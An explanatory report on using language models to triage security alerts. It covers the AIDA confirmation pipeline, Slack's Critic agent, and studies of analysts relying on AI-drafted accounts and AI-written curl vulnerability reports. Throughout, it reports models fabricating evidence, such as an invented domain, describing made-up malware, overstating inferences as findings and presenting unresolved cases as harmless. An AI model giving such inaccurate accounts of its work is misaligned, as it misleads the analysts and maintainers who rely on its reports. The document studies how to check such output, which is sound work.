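A confirmation step looks for evidence that could overturn a suspicion before it is escalated. Tsegai and colleagues built one from language models, called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), after the five simpler methods had failed on ALERT-BENCH. On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA escalated 18.4% of the alerts, with a recall of 0.969 and an F1 of 0.958. That works out to 218 of the 225 attack alerts caught and about 12 false alarms.

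With those error rates and a base rate of 1%, about 45% of AIDA's escalations would be real attacks, compared with 86% for Direct-Prompt, the best of the simpler methods. But Direct-Prompt would miss 40 of every 100 attack alerts, while AIDA would miss three.

### How AIDA reaches a verdict

AIDA has four components. The Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge are the same language model with different instructions. The Executor is ordinary software that runs the searches. Everything they produce goes into the Investigation Ledger, an append-only record. The Executor records the outcome of each search as a set of records, an empty result or a failed call, so a failed search can't be mistaken for one that found nothing.

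The Strategist reads the alert and can request up to five searches. It must then give a verdict of true or false positive, state its confidence and cite the ledger entries that support the verdict. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the retrieved evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't adopt the same framing. It can't search, but it can object that an entry contradicts the verdict or that a specific missing fact could change it. The Judge then either decides the case or names the missing evidence and starts another round, with a limit of three rounds.

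In the published example, a user called rebecca.blake logged in to her email from an address inside the company network. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes, judged them too close together for a person to have made, and called the alert a true positive with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge closed the alert. The Strategist, like AuditBench's models, had inferred more from a sequence of events than the evidence supported.

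The Judge must have concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it must have either evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. The rebecca.blake alert met only the second condition for dismissal. Nobody established that a mail program was responsible, and an intruder who already had the password and a foothold in the network could also have produced seven successful logins and no failed ones. But if the Judge had required positive evidence of a harmless cause every time, many of the sample's 433 alerts for successful email logins might have gone to an analyst.

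AIDA also ran more searches before dismissing an alert (4.8 on average) than before escalating one (2.3). The simpler methods ran about as many before dismissing as before escalating.

### What the review contributed

The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. Since 12 false alarms remained after the review, the Strategist must have raised 43. The review caught no additional attacks because the Strategist had already caught all 218 before the Adversary saw the case. Direct-Prompt had caught 134.

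The rise in recall therefore came from the first stage, and the Strategist's prompt is a likely reason. It states that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, and that for scans, the alert's own contents may be the only evidence. Nearly all of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts come from scans, and the researchers had adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network. They don't report testing the simpler methods with the Strategist's instructions.

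The 31 reversals are the better evidence for confirmation. With GPT-4.1, every case ended in the first round, so the Judge never asked for more evidence and the check was only a rereading of what the Strategist had found. Self-review had done more harm than good on the same alerts. AIDA differs from self-review in that its reviewers don't see the first agent's reasoning and have a stated standard for each verdict, but no experiment tests these differences separately.

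Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA with some of its roles removed, using 300 of the alerts. The counts in the table are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Roles present | Who decides | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategist | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
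| Strategist, Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Only the gap between the full system and the version without a Judge is statistically clear. In that version the Adversary makes the final decision, and it raised more false alarms than the Strategist did alone. The results don't establish that the Adversary helps, since removing it barely changed F1. Removing it also cut the number of tokens by more than half.

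On the full sample of 1,247 alerts, AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or $136 in total. Reviewing the 31 false alarms it removed would have cost $310 at the invented price of $10 per review used earlier. A SOC with 24,000 alerts a day, like the supercomputing center's, would pay about $2,600 a day to run AIDA on all of them.

Results on the 300 alerts varied widely among the other models. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B reached 0.717. Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert but raised 31 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attack alerts, and extra rounds made its results worse, correcting 18 verdicts but changing 33 correct ones to wrong.

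AIDA also did well on a second simulated network, with the same prompts and GPT-4.1. Of 337 alerts there, 20 came from a campaign that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms.

### What an incident requires

Escalating an alert is a separate decision from declaring an incident, which sets off an organisation's response plan. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It follows federal law in defining an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. A violation of security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts.

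The logs for "wipe_history", the invented scheduled task that deleted 40 files under SYSTEM, show the deletion but not whether it was done "without lawful authority". Finding out who created the task would therefore do more to settle the case than any further detail about the deletion.

The definition does not require knowing the intruder's identity, motive or route. Nelson and colleagues leave the sequence of events and the root cause for analysis after an incident is declared. They recommend a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity and urgency. Each organisation sets its own criteria for declaring an incident and applies them to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, taking known false positives into account.

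An analyst may therefore declare an incident partly on assumptions. This is reasonable when time is short, but it makes narrative overreach more dangerous. A responder who reads that an attacker "destroyed forensic evidence" can't tell which part of that statement comes from the logs. Nelson and colleagues also recommend keeping a protected record of facts discovered and actions taken during an investigation. AIDA's ledger keeps a similar record for triage.

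### The ordinary confirmations

The quickest check is often to ask the person whose account was involved. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes a bot that messages an employee as soon as monitoring flags an action, such as running a rarely used command on a server. The bot closes the alert if the employee acknowledges the action, and sends it to the security team if the employee denies it or doesn't answer within a few minutes. An intruder who controlled the employee's Slack account could acknowledge the action, so the bot also requires confirmation on the employee's phone. Some actions go to the security team regardless of the answer. The system in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) asks customers "was this you?" about high-risk transactions and checks their identity with a one-time code.

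The account owner's answer establishes who acted but not whether they were allowed to. An employee stealing data can truthfully confirm having run the command. For "wipe_history", there is no account owner to ask because SYSTEM isn't a person, so the analyst would need to find the machine's administrator.

Change records and asset inventories can answer that kind of question. Change records list maintenance approved in advance, and asset inventories list each machine's purpose and owner. They are especially useful for benign triggers, because they can show that the organisation expected the activity. AIDA could look up which machine an alert came from, but it had no change records or account roles. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding them, because some events stay ambiguous without them. In Canale's simulation, removing the tables that identify people, devices and services cut the recall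 of a pipeline with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite from 30% to 21% and did not reduce false positives.

However, a matching inventory entry doesn't prove that a task is legitimate. If the inventory lists a nightly task called "wipe_history", an intruder can give that name to another task, so the analyst should also compare the task's script with the approved one.

Another option is to look for the same activity in an independent data source. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a case where this matters. An intruder uses a finance analyst's stolen password on a workstation, then moves towards a database server she has never used, and several detection tools raise separate alerts. To connect the alerts, a human security analyst has to confirm how the machines are related, verify the user's privileges and review her past activity, which usually takes several minutes.

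Canale's results suggest that detecting attacks depends heavily on having more than one source. In his simulation, spreading suspicion between linked accounts, machines and services raised recall on attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, within the same limit of ten false positives a day. He also tried his pipelines on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, without another source to check them against. The logins of hired testers posing as intruders looked like millions of legitimate first-time logins. Even with 100 false positives allowed per day, the pipelines found the testers' activity only once.

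### Tracing a claim to a log line

The most direct check on narrative overreach is to trace each statement in an account to the record behind it. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a May 2025 prototype that was little more than a 300-word prompt. It sometimes produced excellent investigations and sometimes jumped to a "convenient or spurious conclusion". Telling the model to question its evidence had mixed success, so Slack's security engineers moved this checking into a separate step, done by a separate agent called the Critic.

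In Slack's current system, "expert" agents search the data and must cite the search behind each finding. A Critic agent can open the cited search and check its exact parameters and raw result. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* reports that the Critic has reviewed 170,000 findings. It rated 10.4% of them "speculative" and another 15.4% "misguided", meaning that the expert gave no evidence or misread it. A model assigned these ratings and there were no human labels to check them against, so the true share of bad findings could be higher or lower. Slack acknowledges that such a review could give false assurance, so it uses a stronger model for the Critic and has it judge only the findings submitted.

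One of Slack's cases began with an alert for loading a kernel module, which is code that runs inside the core of the operating system. The rule had matched the letters "kmod" in a script's path. The logged commands used an option that only lists a module's dependencies, so no module had been loaded. The activity came from a developer installing a software package. One expert agent had searched the wrong field and path and found nothing. The Critic recorded this as a gap in the evidence, not as evidence that the activity was harmless.

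Tracing catches invented facts but not bad inferences from real ones. All four observations about "wipe_history" would pass because they are in the logs. Slack also has its Critic build a timeline and drop findings that don't fit the wider body of evidence. This might not help with "wipe_history" either, because the break-in story fits everything in the logs, and the inventory entry that would refute it isn't part of the evidence until someone looks it up.

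A reviewer that looks only for omissions doesn't confirm anything. *LEGION* compares five agent designs, including one in which a critic identifies gaps in the draft report and the agent then tries to fill them. Like the others, that design still listed many indicators unrelated to the attack. A confirmation step must be able to remove material, but pointing out gaps encourages an agent to add it.

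Testers can also reward tracing. Elastic, a SIEM vendor, instructs its test agent to confirm a suspicion by looking up the suspicious file and searching the logs before it opens a case. A model that states a result without running the necessary search can score at most 6 out of 10. However, all 21 prompts concern the same simulated attack, so the test can't measure how often a model would confirm an attack that hadn't happened.

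### Why independence matters

A second opinion is worth little if it is wrong whenever the first one is. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Keep A for a real attack and F for the first model's flag, and write C for "the check confirms it". The odds that a flagged and confirmed case is real are

P(A | F, C) / P(not A | F, C) = [P(A | F) / P(not A | F)] × [P(C | A, F) / P(C | not A, F)]

The first bracket is the odds after the first verdict. The second is the factor by which the check changes those odds. Its denominator is the chance that the check wrongly confirms a harmless case *that the first model has already flagged*. The check's error rate on harmless cases in general is a good guide to this chance only if its errors are independent of the first model's. If the check confirms every case that the first model flags, the second bracket is 1 and the odds don't change.

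If 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, a first model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 attacks and 495 harmless alerts. Suppose we then add a check that would have the same error rates if it ran on all 10,000 alerts.

Suppose first that the errors are independent because the check uses different data. The check then confirms 81 of the 90 attacks (90%) and about 25 of the 495 false alarms (5%). The second bracket is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

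Now suppose the check reads the same log lines and alarming file names as the first model, and wrongly confirms 80% of the 495 false alarms, or 396. Its overall false positive rate can still be 5%, which allows 495 errors, if the other 99 fall on the 9,405 harmless alerts that the first model cleared. Suppose it also confirms 87 of the 90 flagged attacks and three of the ten that the first model missed, which keeps its overall recall at 90%. The second bracket is then (87/90) / 0.80, or about 1.2.

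| | Attacks confirmed | Harmless alerts confirmed | Precision | Flagged attacks not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 90 | 495 | 15% | – |
| Independent check | 81 | 25 | 77% | 9 |
| Correlated check | 87 | 396 | 18% | 3 |

A vendor who tested the two checks separately from the first model would find them equally accurate.

AIDA's results allow a rough estimate of the same ratio. The Judge upheld all 218 of the Strategist's correct escalations and 12 of its 43 false ones, so the ratio is 1 / (12/43), or about 3.6. At a base rate of 1%, a review with that ratio would raise precision from 19% to 45%. A model can therefore add information when it reviews the work of an identical model, at least on these alerts.

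Errors that come from missing evidence are harder to remove this way. AIDA's only miss on the second network came from a search for a web address that occurred just once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed on the wrong verdict. The five simpler methods shared a model and a set of search tools, and their errors also overlapped. Of the 225 attack alerts, 26 were missed by all five methods, compared with about nine expected if their misses had been independent.

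Ordinary confirmations, such as a confirmation on an employee's phone or an entry in a change record, come from outside the logs, so a strange file name is unlikely to mislead both the first model and the check.

### What a check can cost

The independent check in the example removes 470 false alarms but fails to confirm nine real attacks. If unconfirmed cases are closed, the SOC saves $4,700 at $10 per review and loses $900,000 at the invented $100,000 per missed attack. With reviews that cheap, a failed confirmation should lower a case's priority without closing it. The check is more useful before a disruptive action, where a rise in precision from 15% to 77% can change the decision, although 77% would still fall just short of the 80% threshold for isolating the online shop's order server.

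Canale's recommended pipeline limits the loss of real attacks by restricting which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if it calls them benign with at least 90% confidence. Across three simulated two-day periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and lost none, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it lost four of 23 attacks.

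Checks also take time. AIDA's take only seconds, but an employee may need minutes to answer, and a human reviewer may need longer. Canale compared automatic containment with human review of every alert. The automatic version contained 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. The version with human review contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes, but it required 76 reviews a day instead of six.

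Asking the account's owner can also warn the intruder. In Slack's system, an intruder in control of the employee's account can't confirm the alert without the employee's phone, but can still read the bot's message and learn that someone has noticed. The intruder then has a few minutes to copy data, erase traces or move to another account. It is safer to start with checks the intruder can't see, such as inventories and logs, and to phone the owner if the account itself is suspect.

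Security teams sometimes delay on purpose to watch an intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems. They advise consulting the legal department first.

### Acting first and confirming afterwards

Let p be the probability of a real attack, H the harm an intruder would do while the check runs, and K the cost of acting against a harmless case until someone reverses the action. If the check would settle the matter, acting first is cheaper when

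p × H > (1 − p) × K

This is the earlier break-even rule with H as the cost of waiting. Reversible actions suit it because K can be very small. For example, ending a user's session only forces the user to sign in again. If that costs $2 of an employee's time and a stolen session would do $1,000 of harm during a ten-minute check, acting first costs less on average whenever p is above 0.2%. At a base rate of 1%, an alert flagged by the average SecAlertBench model has a 1.8% chance of being real, which is well above that threshold. Slack's Anomaly Event Response system automates this kind of response. When it detects an anomaly it supports, it ends the user's sessions and always writes an entry to an audit log, so someone can check the decision afterwards.

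Nelson and colleagues suggest considering automation for actions such as quarantining malicious files or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. They also advise letting people choose containment actions manually, and suggest considering how long a measure should last, for example a workaround that must be removed within hours. A time limit matters because even a reversible action stays in place if no one remembers to undo it.

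An action that can be undone can still do lasting harm. An online shop can reconnect its order server in a minute, but it won't recover the sales it lost while the server was isolated. Wiping a computer is worse, since it may also destroy the evidence that would have settled the case.

K also depends on the time of day. At two in the morning, isolating the accounts department's computer would probably interrupt only the nightly backup. If the inventory search is available and takes seconds, the SOC should run it first. If the inventory is down and the only person who could explain the "wipe_history" task is asleep, the SOC can isolate the computer, keep its logs, and reconnect it before the accountants arrive if the task turns out to be maintenance.

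## How analysts use accounts written by an AI

In most of the systems described so far, a person eventually reads the model's account, and an SOC may count on that person to notice claims that go beyond the evidence. Analysts may not always catch them, since those tested by Moosmann and colleagues often couldn't explain even their own correct verdicts.

### Incident summaries at Google

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write the summary that closes an investigation at Google. They took 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each ticket, including the notes analysts made while working but not their final summary. The model only had to condense the notes, without investigating,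 and they prompted it to stick to facts and make no assumptions.

The study involved 18 of Google's security analysts. In the first part, 15 of them read tickets and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They mentioned factual errors in the model's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and in the human summary in nine (4%). They mentioned details missing from the model's summary in 73 comparisons (35%), but found it more complete than the human summary in 87.

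Some of the errors were minor, such as giving an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Others were clear narrative overreach. One summary presented a guess about how a key had leaked as a finding. Another implied that a compromised machine had been running a machine learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was. Some errors instead made a case look safer than it was known to be. One draft said a ticket was closed because "no action needed", but the analyst's closing note said it was closed for lack of supporting data. The draft presented an unresolved case as harmless, much as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did when their searches came back empty.

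The 42% covers only errors that a reader noticed and reported. The researchers who categorised the answers had no access to the tickets, so they couldn't look for errors that every reader had missed. About four analysts judged each summary. Comparing their answers would show how often one reader misses an error that another reports, but Kramer and colleagues publish only totals for each type of incident.

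In the second part, analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing a draft from the model and the rest from scratch. They reported correcting factual errors at least "a little" in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%). Half of the drafts needed changes to at least 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two more analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17. This is a good result for people and models working together, but the model's draft may not be the only cause. Analysts wrote the originals during live investigations and may have been in a hurry. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from a blank page in the same experiment. The two judges also gave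 only preferences and didn't count errors, so the study doesn't establish how many of the model's errors survived the editing. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may miss some.

One participant valued writing summaries because it "forces me to zoom out of the details" and check that everything adds up. An analyst who starts from a finished draft might skip that check, though the study didn't test this.

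### What analysts keep, delete and question

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for practitioners' experiences in 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025, nearly all from one cybersecurity forum. They did not interview or survey anyone. Of the 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. One poster had asked a model about malware with a made-up name, and the model described it. Another complained that models invent evidence for their wrong conclusions.

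The Reddit posters described checking models' output by hand, and many let a model analyse an alert but not act on it. Ten posts complained about the extra work of checking, and one poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents. But 18 posts praised models for removing false positives. The researchers could not verify the posters' jobs, and people who discuss AI on Reddit may not be typical analysts.

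Surveys also suggest that errors are common. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% of whom saw significant shortcomings in AI used for detection or response, including false positives and confident answers that turned out to be wrong. In a survey covered by ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nine in ten respondents said an AI-recommended action had led to an incorrect outcome. Neither figure is an error rate per case, since a respondent could answer yes after one bad experience.

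Similar concerns came up in interviews with 28 professionals at 26 organisations, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own study is more informative because it records what analysts did with AI-drafted reports on 108 real tickets. Six experienced analysts at a university SOC used an agent called the Companion between late April and July 2026. It searched the SOC's logs and drafted a report, which the analyst could file, edit or discard. The analysts kept at least some of the text on 98 tickets but agreed with the verdict on only 72. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets.

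Two drafts contained errors relevant to narrative overreach. In one, the alert reported that a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert linked to a sample of that malware for reference. The Companion's draft described the sample as if someone had found it on the machine and said the traffic matched the malware's behaviour, even though it also noted that a search for matching program activity on the machine had found nothing. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

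The other draft listed a suspicious domain that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The domain looked plausible because it followed the same naming pattern as the domains the alert was about. The analyst discovered that it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

The researchers, who had the raw search results, recorded that domain as the only fabricated evidence in the 108 tickets. The malware story doesn't count as fabricated evidence because the sample was real and only its connection to the machine was wrong. The analysts caught both errors, but no independent analyst reworked the tickets, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

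On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They often had a good reason. Many of the uncertain drafts concerned a tunnelling service that the analysts knew was ordinary on a network where students run their own devices, and the Companion had no way to look this up. But if the final report leaves out that reason, a later reader can't tell whether the firm conclusion came from the logs or from the analyst's knowledge of the network.

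### When the verdict is wrong

Measuring how a wrong verdict affects analysts' decisions requires a comparison with analysts who received no verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports such a comparison, done for Microsoft, which sells the agent tested. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. In one group, 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its explanation. A control group of 52 had no AI help. The third group got the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know about the agent.

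The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted errors by reversing the verdict on some of them and replacing the explanation with one that fitted the false verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. The table compares the group that saw the verdicts with the control group.

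| Email | Agent's verdict | Called malicious by analysts who saw the verdict | Called malicious by the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group. A false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, as the difference between 54% and 48% could easily be chance. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +25 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the 29-point effect of a false "not malicious" verdict.

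The control group flagged 48% of these harmless emails, partly because the pay rewarded suspicion. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. By the earlier break-even rule, flagging an email earns more points on average whenever its chance of being malicious is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Analysts who already flag about half of the harmless emails have less room to become more suspicious.

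Analysts rejected 46% of the false "malicious" verdicts, which supports Bono's conclusion that they don't rubber-stamp such verdicts. But their review was weak as a confirmation step. They confirmed 88% of the true "malicious" verdicts and 54% of the false ones, so a true verdict was only about 1.6 times as likely to be confirmed as a false one. In AIDA, the ratio was about 3.6, although the task was different. In the earlier example with 90 flagged attacks and 495 false alarms, reviewers with Bono's rates would confirm about 79 attacks and 267 false alarms, raising precision from 15% to 23%. Analysts might do better on ordinary false alarms, since the planted ones came from only five emails, which the control group found harder than other harmless emails.

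The experiment also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the written account, because the account was in a separate file that analysts could ignore. The order of the emails may have mattered too, since analysts who saw the verdicts got the emails labeled "malicious" first. The third group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so it could have isolated this effect, but the published results for wrong verdicts compare only the other two groups.

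Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono argues that having analysts review them would add little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent, but his own figures leave room for disagreement. Analysts recognised 54% of the malicious emails even after seeing a false "not malicious" verdict, and an SOC that closes these emails automatically loses all of those detections.

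Other controlled evidence is less useful here because an average improvement doesn't show what happens in the cases the AI gets wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using Dropzone AI's product were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. The sample was 148 security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*.

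### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output at the expense of other evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Anchoring is a more general effect in which the first judgement or number people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it. That anchor can come from a machine or a colleague, or even be an arbitrary number.

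Suppose an analyst reads "An attacker destroyed forensic evidence" before opening the logs for the task "wipe_history". The 40 deleted files may then seem to confirm the claim, although a nightly cleanup would also delete files. An analyst who saw the logs first might ask who created the task. Anchoring would cause a triage error in this way, but none of the experiments described here isolates the effect.

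The effect of the false "not malicious" verdicts is consistent with automation bias and anchoring, but also with sensible trust. Bono told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. An email with that verdict therefore had about a 5% chance of being malicious, well below the 20% at which flagging became worthwhile. Overruling the agent was justified only if the analyst's own evidence was nearly five times as likely for a malicious email as for a harmless one. An analyst could therefore miss a planted attack while following a good policy.

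People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study from outside security, compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something themselves and then received AI advice that sometimes contradicted them. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Having already committed to an answer may have made them harder to persuade, whether the advice was right or wrong.

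How much either bias matters in an SOC depends on what analysts use the model for. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, cites a ten-month study in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and data, not to make final decisions. Analysts who use the model this way have no verdict to copy, though a misleading interpretation can still affect their decisions.

### How a fluent chronology could hide missing evidence

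A chronological account can mislead even if every event in it is real. "The script deleted 40 files and then the intruder moved to the file server" gives two logged events in order, and readers may infer from the order that one led to the other. Missing evidence is also easy to overlook in prose. A table with an empty cell for "who created the task" shows the gap, but a paragraph can go from the task to the deletion without mentioning who created the task.

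This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by giving analysts the same evidence both as a story and as a list. AuditBench's high explanation scores don't show whether it is correct, since they cover only real attacks.

The prompt in the Google study may have encouraged the model to fill gaps, which might explain some of the invented remedies. It asked for two or three sentences covering what had happened, what the investigation had found, what people had done about it and what the current status was. If a ticket didn't answer one of these questions, the model had to use part of that short summary to say so or make up an answer. The prompt gave examples of complete stories but none of an unresolved case. Kramer and colleagues didn't test other prompts.

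Faulty logs can make events appear in the wrong order. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an opinion article on a Russian security site, argues that an AI could build a convincing but wrong sequence from servers with inaccurate clocks or missing logs. He gives no documented case. Suppose, though, that the time of the "wipe_history" transfer came from the file server, and that server's clock was five minutes fast. A transfer recorded at 02:02 would really have happened at 01:57, before the script ran, so it couldn't have been the intruder's next step after the deletion. Someone reading a polished account couldn't tell that the order was wrong unless its author had compared the clocks.

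### Presenting the account differently

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes studies of how signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' escalation decisions as scant. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, provides one of the few experiments. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation:

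| Explanation shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual: what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence level, with reasons available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Prose was the quickest to use, but some participants accepted it uncritically, and novices tended to trust it too much. The last two formats led to significantly more correct decisions than prose. Rajhans gives no separate results for wrong recommendations, so those formats may have helped people reject bad advice, accept good advice or both. The experiment was small, with 96 decisions for each format.

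Explanations can fail because analysts don't read them. Hahn and colleagues cite a study of an explanation tool in actual use, which found that analysts rarely consulted it and that it didn't make them more accurate.

Analysts at the university SOC initially distrusted the Companion's written search results, and one insisted on repeating every search. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each source as evidence. The Companion's model could produce only text, so it couldn't have invented the images. Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in the reports for 95 of those tickets. The researchers measured use, not accuracy, and changed other features during the same period.

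Checking screenshots, like tracing claims to log lines, doesn't expose bad inferences. In the malware case, the Companion looked up the sample on VirusTotal. A genuine screenshot of that page would have shown real malware that had nothing to do with the machine.

Marking statements as "observed" or "inferred" targets that kind of error more directly. The claim that the malware was on the machine would have needed either the label "inferred" or the label "observed", which the analyst could have checked and found false. None of these studies tested such labels. Analysts might also delete the labels, as they deleted the Companion's uncertainty on 26 tickets, and later readers of the final report would then not see them.

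These experiments also did not test lists of rival explanations. The closest thing they tested was counterfactuals, such as "This alert would have lower priority if the address were not on a threat list," which describe what drives the recommendation. A rival explanation, such as "The nightly backup would produce the same transfer," offers another cause for the evidence and suggests a search that could distinguish the two. A model that lists rivals could still omit the right one, and a long list of unlikely causes would waste the analyst's time.

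Showing the evidence before the verdict, or having analysts record their own judgement first, should reduce anchoring. Some practitioners already work roughly this way. Nath and colleagues quote one poster who gives a model logs and timelines partly to validate findings the poster has already made. *What is Human in Judgment?* also collected people's own judgements first, but measuring the benefit requires a comparison with people who see the AI's answer first. There seems to be no such comparison with SOC analysts.

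An analyst who judges a case before seeing the model's verdict must do much of the work that the model was supposed to save. An SOC could reserve this approach for cases where the next step is disruptive, such as isolating a server. It could also test the approach by planting wrong verdicts in a training queue and varying whether analysts see them before or after judging. If the order had as large an effect as the false "not malicious" verdicts had in Bono's trial, about 40 judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

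## AI-written vulnerability reports and the test of reproduction

An analyst can check an account of an incident only against the records it left behind. Software maintainers, who look after a program's code, also receive accounts written by language models, but these describe flaws in the code, so a maintainer can often test them by running the program. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with an estimated 20 to 30 billion installations.

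Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on these reports since January 2024. The figures are his own counts, often rounded, and he has used them to ask companies for funding. But since October 2026 the project has handled minor vulnerabilities in public, so anyone can check many of its recent verdicts.

### The work behind one report

As Stenberg explains in *The pressure* (2026), a maintainer first verifies the reported flaw and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the maintainer writes a patch, finds out when the flaw entered the code, and drafts a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the security team. A false report needs only the first step, but that step can be slow because the maintainer has to rule out a flaw that someone else is sure exists.

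In mid-2025 curl's security team had seven members. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that each report occupied three or four of them for about 30 minutes each, and sometimes for up to three hours, which is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. The team was receiving about two reports a week, and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, so it handled about 20 reports, or 30 to 240 person-hours of work, for each real one. The true average is probably nearer the lower figure, since few reports took three hours. Even so, some members may have had only three hours a week for curl in total.

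Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", his term for worthless reports that a model had evidently written. Roughly three quarters were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor recognisable slop. He suspected that AI was involved in many of these but couldn't confirm it, so his figures don't establish how much language models contributed to the fall in quality.

### A buffer overflow that could not happen

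Stenberg's list of slop includes a report from 28 December 2023 about curl's code for WebSocket, a way of keeping a two-way connection open between a program and a server. In the report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), a user called hackers_ claimed that this code had a buffer overflow, a flaw that makes a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can sometimes use the excess data to take control of the program.

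The user's evidence was a call to strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking whether it fits. According to the user, an attacker could supply an overlong value in a crafted request, overflow the buffer and run code of their own. The code did the following:

1. curl generated 16 random bytes itself.
2. It encoded them as text, which always gives 24 characters and an end marker, or 25 bytes.
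3. It compared the length of the text with the size of the destination, 40 bytes, and stopped with an error if the text would not fit.
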